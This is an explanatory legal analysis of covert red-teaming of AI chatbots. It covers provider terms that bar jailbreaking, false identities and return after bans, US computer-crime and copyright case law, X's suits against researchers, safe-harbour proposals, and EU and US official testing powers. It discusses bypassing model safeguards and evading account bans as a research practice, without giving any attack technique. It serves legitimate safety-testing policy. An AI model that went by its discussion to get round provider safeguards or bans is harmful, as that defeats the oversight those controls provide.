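A researcher who opens an account under an invented name and asks a chatbot for help with a scam has usually broken a contract before the model answers. Whether they have also broken a law depends on the country, on what they asked for and on whether they came back after a ban. The provider can waive some of the risks but not others:

| Risk | Who can act on it | What the provider's permission changes |
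|---|---|---|
| Losing the account | The provider | It can promise not to ban, but then nobody can measure the ban |
| Breach of contract | The provider | It can waive the terms or promise not to sue |
| Computer-crime and anti-circumvention law | Prosecutors and, in the US, the provider | Much of the case disappears, because the provider authorised the access |
| Laws against the content itself | Prosecutors | Usually nothing |

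### What the companies' terms prohibit

The four companies that GAO tested all prohibit much of what a covert test involves. The wording below comes from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* and *Terms of Service* (both 2026). SpaceXSI is the current name of xAI, which makes Grok.

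| Company | Bypassing safeguards | False identity | Returning after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bars bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Registration details must be "accurate and complete" | No specific clause |
| Anthropic | Bars it "without prior authorization from Anthropic" | Account details must be "correct, current, and complete" | Bars circumventing a ban "through the use of a different account" |
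| Google | Bars jailbreaking "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs" | Bars fake accounts and "misrepresenting who you are in order to violate these terms" | No specific clause |
| SpaceXSI | Bars it unless the user is "part of an official Red Team" or has written consent | Registration details must be "accurate and complete" | Bars anyone "previously removed from the Service" |

Testers could avoid breaking the identity rules by signing up under their own names and paying with their own cards. This works until the first ban. Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning under any name, and also bars people from opening several accounts to avoid detection. OpenAI's terms don't mention returning after a ban, but its help page on deactivated accounts lists circumventing "security or access restrictions" among the reasons for closing an account.

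Testers can't avoid these terms by reaching the model another way. OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, which covers businesses, also bars bypassing safety mitigations. Google's terms apply even to people who aren't signed in. Anyone who uses Grok inside the social network X agrees to X's terms instead of SpaceXSI's. X's terms have explicitly banned jailbreaking since January 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

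On the enforcement page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, so a tester who used a personal account could lose years of email. Google also promises to notify users once it confirms a violation, which should give a tester of Gemini a dated sign of detection if Google keeps the promise.

The terms also shift legal costs to users. Anthropic and SpaceXSI require every consumer to cover the company's losses from a breach. OpenAI and Google require this only of businesses and organisations, which would include a university or a newspaper, and Google limits it to legal proceedings brought by third parties. Anthropic's terms go further by prohibiting conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, that could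 cover an accurate report that Anthropic is slow to ban users.

### When breaking the terms becomes a crime

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Companies can also sue under it. If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised, most covert testers would be committing a crime.

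In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers asked a court, before anyone had charged them, whether breaking a website's terms of service was a crime. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to post fake jobseeker profiles and job listings to find out whether recruitment websites discriminate by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited such posts. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington, John Bates, ruled that breaking a public website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA, because otherwise every website owner could decide what counts as a crime. He then dismissed the case as moot, since the researchers' plan wasn't a crime. The reasoning may persuade other judges, but a trial court's ruling doesn't bind them.

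In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered when a person "exceeds authorized access" to a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. His job gave him access to the database, though not for that purpose. The Court held by six votes to three that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because someone who is allowed into a part of a computer doesn't commit this offence by entering it for a bad reason. The test is whether the "gates" to that part are up or down for that person. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a contract can close one too.

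A tester with a working account is in a fairly good position under these two rulings, because the provider gave them access and a jailbreak normally changes what the model writes without opening anyone else's files. But no ruling settles whether a jailbreak exceeds authorised access, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* considers a developer lawsuit on this basis a real risk.

Coming back after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company collected Facebook users' data with the users' consent. Facebook told the company in writing to stop and blocked its network address, but the company switched addresses and continued. The federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking the terms wasn't enough for liability under the CFAA, but that continuing after Facebook had explicitly withdrawn permission was. A ban notice may well count as withdrawing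 permission. The re-entry rate is therefore the hardest of the four measures to collect lawfully without the provider's consent.

The Justice Department announced in May 2022 that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy also says that certain breaches of terms, such as opening fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites, don't by themselves justify federal charges. That covers roughly what Wilson and Mislove had planned. But the policy defines good-faith research as work on a security flaw or vulnerability, done in a way meant to avoid harm, and a provider's slowness to ban an account may not count as a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues use a wider definition than the department's, which includes research on any behaviour that a company's usage policy prohibits. The department's policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or private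 companies, and the department can change it.

A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show at least $5,000 of losses within a year. If a provider's reviewers spend two hours on each of 40 test accounts, at $50 an hour, the review costs $4,000. A single test that looks like a bomb plot and draws in lawyers and investigators could push the total past the threshold. The provider might still lose, because the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* described the losses that the law covers as technological harms, such as damaged files, and time spent reading conversations seems to be a different kind of loss.

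### X's lawsuits against its critics

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group whose researchers later posed as teenagers planning attacks. The Center had published reports on hate speech and disinformation on the platform. X alleged that the Center had automatically collected (scraped) posts in breach of X's terms of service, and had used another organisation's login to reach data held by a monitoring company. X sought compensation for the loss of advertisers.

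Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). X had sued over how the Center collected the data, but it sought damages for what people did after reading the reports. It hadn't sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. Breyer concluded that X was trying to punish the Center for its speech. The CFAA claim also failed, because X hadn't described the kind of technological loss that the law covers. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, had joined three other groups in a brief against using contract claims "as a weapon to punish criticism", according to its *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

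X appealed, so a tester's lawyer should check the outcome before relying on the order. The order doesn't make breaches of contract lawful. A provider that asked only for the cost of investigating the test accounts, or for a court order to stop the test, would have a stronger claim than X did. OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most disputes but let the company go to court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse".

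Where a case is heard also matters. California lets defendants ask for early dismissal of suits that target speech on public issues, which helped the Center. SpaceXSI's consumer terms send disputes to courts in two Texas counties. Texas has a similar law, but the federal appeals court covering Texas held in 2019 that the law doesn't apply in federal courts.

A defendant can also spend heavily on a lawsuit even if it wins. X sued another critic, Media Matters, which had reported that advertisements were appearing next to extremist posts. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that an appeals court lifted an order blocking X's suits in Ireland and Singapore. The court held that Media Matters had waited too long to object, and didn't decide whether X was right. Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars on the fight,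 far more than most university research groups could afford.

### Copyright law and illegal content

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A provider could argue that its safeguards are such a measure. Security researchers were worried enough about this law to request an exemption, which they won. Supporters of AI research petitioned for another exemption to cover tests of AI models for bias and other flaws.

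The US Copyright Office rejected that request in October 2024. It found that an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't remove the researchers' difficulties, which came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms. The decision leaves testers without explicit protection, but it suggests that section 1201 is a smaller obstacle than the companies' terms of service and account bans.

Some requests are legally risky even with the provider's permission. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content, particularly images and video, can be a crime even during red-teaming. The clearest example is sexual imagery of children. US law has no general exception for researchers who create or keep it, so a covert tester can't lawfully check whether an image generator produces it.

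In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to get around this problem. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate such images, without the testers committing an offence. An authorised body could in principle test a company without warning it, but the amendment is meant to make models safe before release. It concerns what a model can produce and does not address how quickly a provider bans people who request the images.

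Text can be illegal too. In Britain it is an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Since 2019 the law has stated that journalism and academic research can be a reasonable excuse. A reporter or university could therefore defend a test like GAO's more easily there than a curious member of the public could, but would still have to satisfy a court that the work was genuine.

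### The proposal for a safe harbour

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their access as authorised under the CFAA, bring no DMCA claims and waive any terms that prohibit the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts.

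They had evidence that bans were a practical problem. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that it reproduced copyrighted images. The artist received no warning or explanation and lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

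That case is also slight evidence that banned users can return. Midjourney blocked banned users' credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts harder to open, but anyone a company suspends repeatedly must have regained access between suspensions.

The suspensions don't show how often researchers lose their accounts, because Longpre and colleagues drew on their own experience and informal conversations. They acknowledge that this leaves out everyone who was too worried to start, and they describe enforcement at OpenAI as often lax. Worried researchers may also pick harmless topics to protect the accounts they need for other work, which would most discourage tests of bans for serious misuse.

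Companies have only partly adopted the proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its legal promise to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks but made no explicit legal promise, according to a summary by several of the same researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Google and SpaceXSI now include exceptions for approved testers in their terms. Google also added language on exceptions for some journalistic and academic uses in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, but it says only that it "may" make them, so someone planning a test can't rely on getting one.

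Appeals processes have spread further. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined. Google and Anthropic were not among the three, but both now have one.

### Permission that arrives after the ban

A technical safe harbour is a good idea for most research, but it would ruin a covert test of account enforcement. If the provider can't ban the account, the tester can't measure the time to ban. In one version of the proposal, universities or other trusted bodies would approve researchers and give them access keys that the company can trace. Every request would then carry a label, and the accounts would in effect be exempt from enforcement.

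A legal safe harbour avoids this problem because it limits the company's legal action without changing how its reviewers work. A company can publish a promise not to sue without knowing who will rely on it or when. To protect a covert test, the promise would also have to cover false names, multiple accounts and returns after a ban, which a promise written for jailbreak research might leave out.

Longpre and colleagues also propose that companies reinstate researchers whom they have wrongly penalised. With some changes, this would suit a covert test:

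1. The company publishes a standing promise to restore testers who meet stated conditions.
2. The tester deposits a plan and a sealed list of accounts with an independent body.
3. The company enforces its rules as usual and bans whomever it catches.
4. The tester reveals the list by a fixed date, and the independent body checks that the accounts did only what the plan allowed.
5. The company lifts its blocks on the testers' names, cards, devices and personal accounts.

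The test accounts can stay closed, since the testers no longer need them. But a graduate student shouldn't lose access to a tool they need for the rest of their career, or get a whole laboratory's network blocked.

Ordinary appeals are a poor substitute because they are meant to correct mistaken bans, whereas a covert tester has to argue that the company should lift a correct one. Anthropic also requires users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, so a tester with ten banned accounts would have to file ten appeals.

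The sealed list would stop Victor from claiming the promise after a ban, but he could still register a false research plan beforehand. The independent body would therefore need to check who applicants are. The company shouldn't make the final decision alone, because a company that has just failed a test is badly placed to judge the tester's motives. Longpre and colleagues criticised Meta and Anthropic for keeping "sole discretion" over who counts as acting in good faith.

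The promise would also have to specify when testers must report a jailbreak, since an early report can end the test. Longpre and colleagues expect researchers to report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The rules could require immediate reports only for flaws that an expert grades as dangerous, and let testers report the rest after the test accounts have finished their run.

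### Official powers to test under cover

The strongest official power to test covertly comes from a European Union law written for ordinary products. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 lets market-surveillance authorities, which check whether goods on sale follow EU rules, acquire samples "under a cover identity", so an inspector can buy a toy without telling the shop who they work for. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act applies this regulation to AI systems and lets authorities use the power remotely. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the chatbot built on it, Article 75 gives a similar supervisory role to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

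On its face, this would let an official open a chatbot account under an invented name. It is less clear whether it would cover the test itself, because the authority would have to argue that a subscription is a sample and that sending prohibited requests for two weeks is a way of inspecting it. The authority would also have to be checking compliance with a legal duty, and the AI Act sets no deadline for banning misusers. The Act does require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If a developer tells regulators that account bans are one of its safeguards, a covert test could help show whether the claim is true.

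The Commission has a separate power under Article 92 to evaluate general-purpose models. It must send the company a request that states its purpose and sets a deadline for access, so the company knows about the evaluation.

The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, comes closer to a safe harbour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. That chapter commits companies to give independent evaluators free access to their models. The companies also promise no legal or technical retaliation over tests or published findings if the evaluators follow conditions on matters such as user data and public safety. They agree not to train on the test conversations without permission, which would prevent one kind of test contamination. (By contrast, Anthropic's consumer terms let it train on conversations flagged for safety review,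 even if the user has opted out.) But evaluators apply to the company for access, so the company knows who they are. The ban on "technical retaliation" could also protect their accounts from suspension, in which case they couldn't measure how the company suspends accounts for misuse.

US law offers less. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but these are disclosure rules and don't provide for testing. Illinois goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). That requirement doesn't authorise auditors to open accounts under false names, though a developer and its auditor could agree to this, much as European banks agree to surprise attacks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals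 in Congress that would set up government evaluations of advanced models. One would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could read the logs that covert testers never see, but the staff would know they were there. None of the three proposals is law, so they don't yet give anyone the power to test unannounced.

### Auditors, journalists, academics and competitors

A government auditor has the best legal position in the US, though its protection is incomplete. The DMCA's anti-circumvention rule exempts lawfully authorised investigations by federal or state employees and contractors. The CFAA's exception is narrower, covering law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, and GAO isn't obviously either. In practice, a provider would gain little by suing GAO, an office of Congress, for sending test prompts to its chatbot. UK AISI would risk more by testing covertly, because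 its other work depends on the companies' cooperation.

Journalists have no general right to break contracts, but US courts limit what a company can recover from them. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC*, television reporters used false CVs to get jobs at a supermarket chain and secretly filmed how it handled food. A jury awarded more than $5.5 million in punitive damages. In 1999 an appeals court reduced the total to two dollars, one for trespass and one for disloyalty to the employer. As in X's case against the Center, Food Lion couldn't use other claims to recover losses from bad publicity without meeting the standard for defamation. A newspaper that tested bans would still risk liability under the CFAA if it returned to a service after being banned.

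Academics can rely on the Justice Department's policy, and on OpenAI's legal promise if their work fits its wording. Their university's ethics committee and legal department will read the plan first, which adds protection but also delay. US researchers who test for housing discrimination are better off, because the Supreme Court held in 1982 that a tester who receives false information about a home can sue under fair-housing law, even if they never meant to rent it. No comparable US law recognises testers of AI services.

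Competitors have the weakest legal case. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all bar users from developing competing models or products with their services. Meta's contractors, who posed as teenagers on rival chatbots, didn't necessarily break that rule by recording the answers, but training Meta's own chatbot on them would have been a much clearer breach. A rival would also struggle to show that its research was *primarily* meant to promote safety, as the Justice Department's definition requires. California's early-dismissal law also has an exception for companies that make commercial statements about a competitor's products, so Meta might not get the protection that helped the Center.
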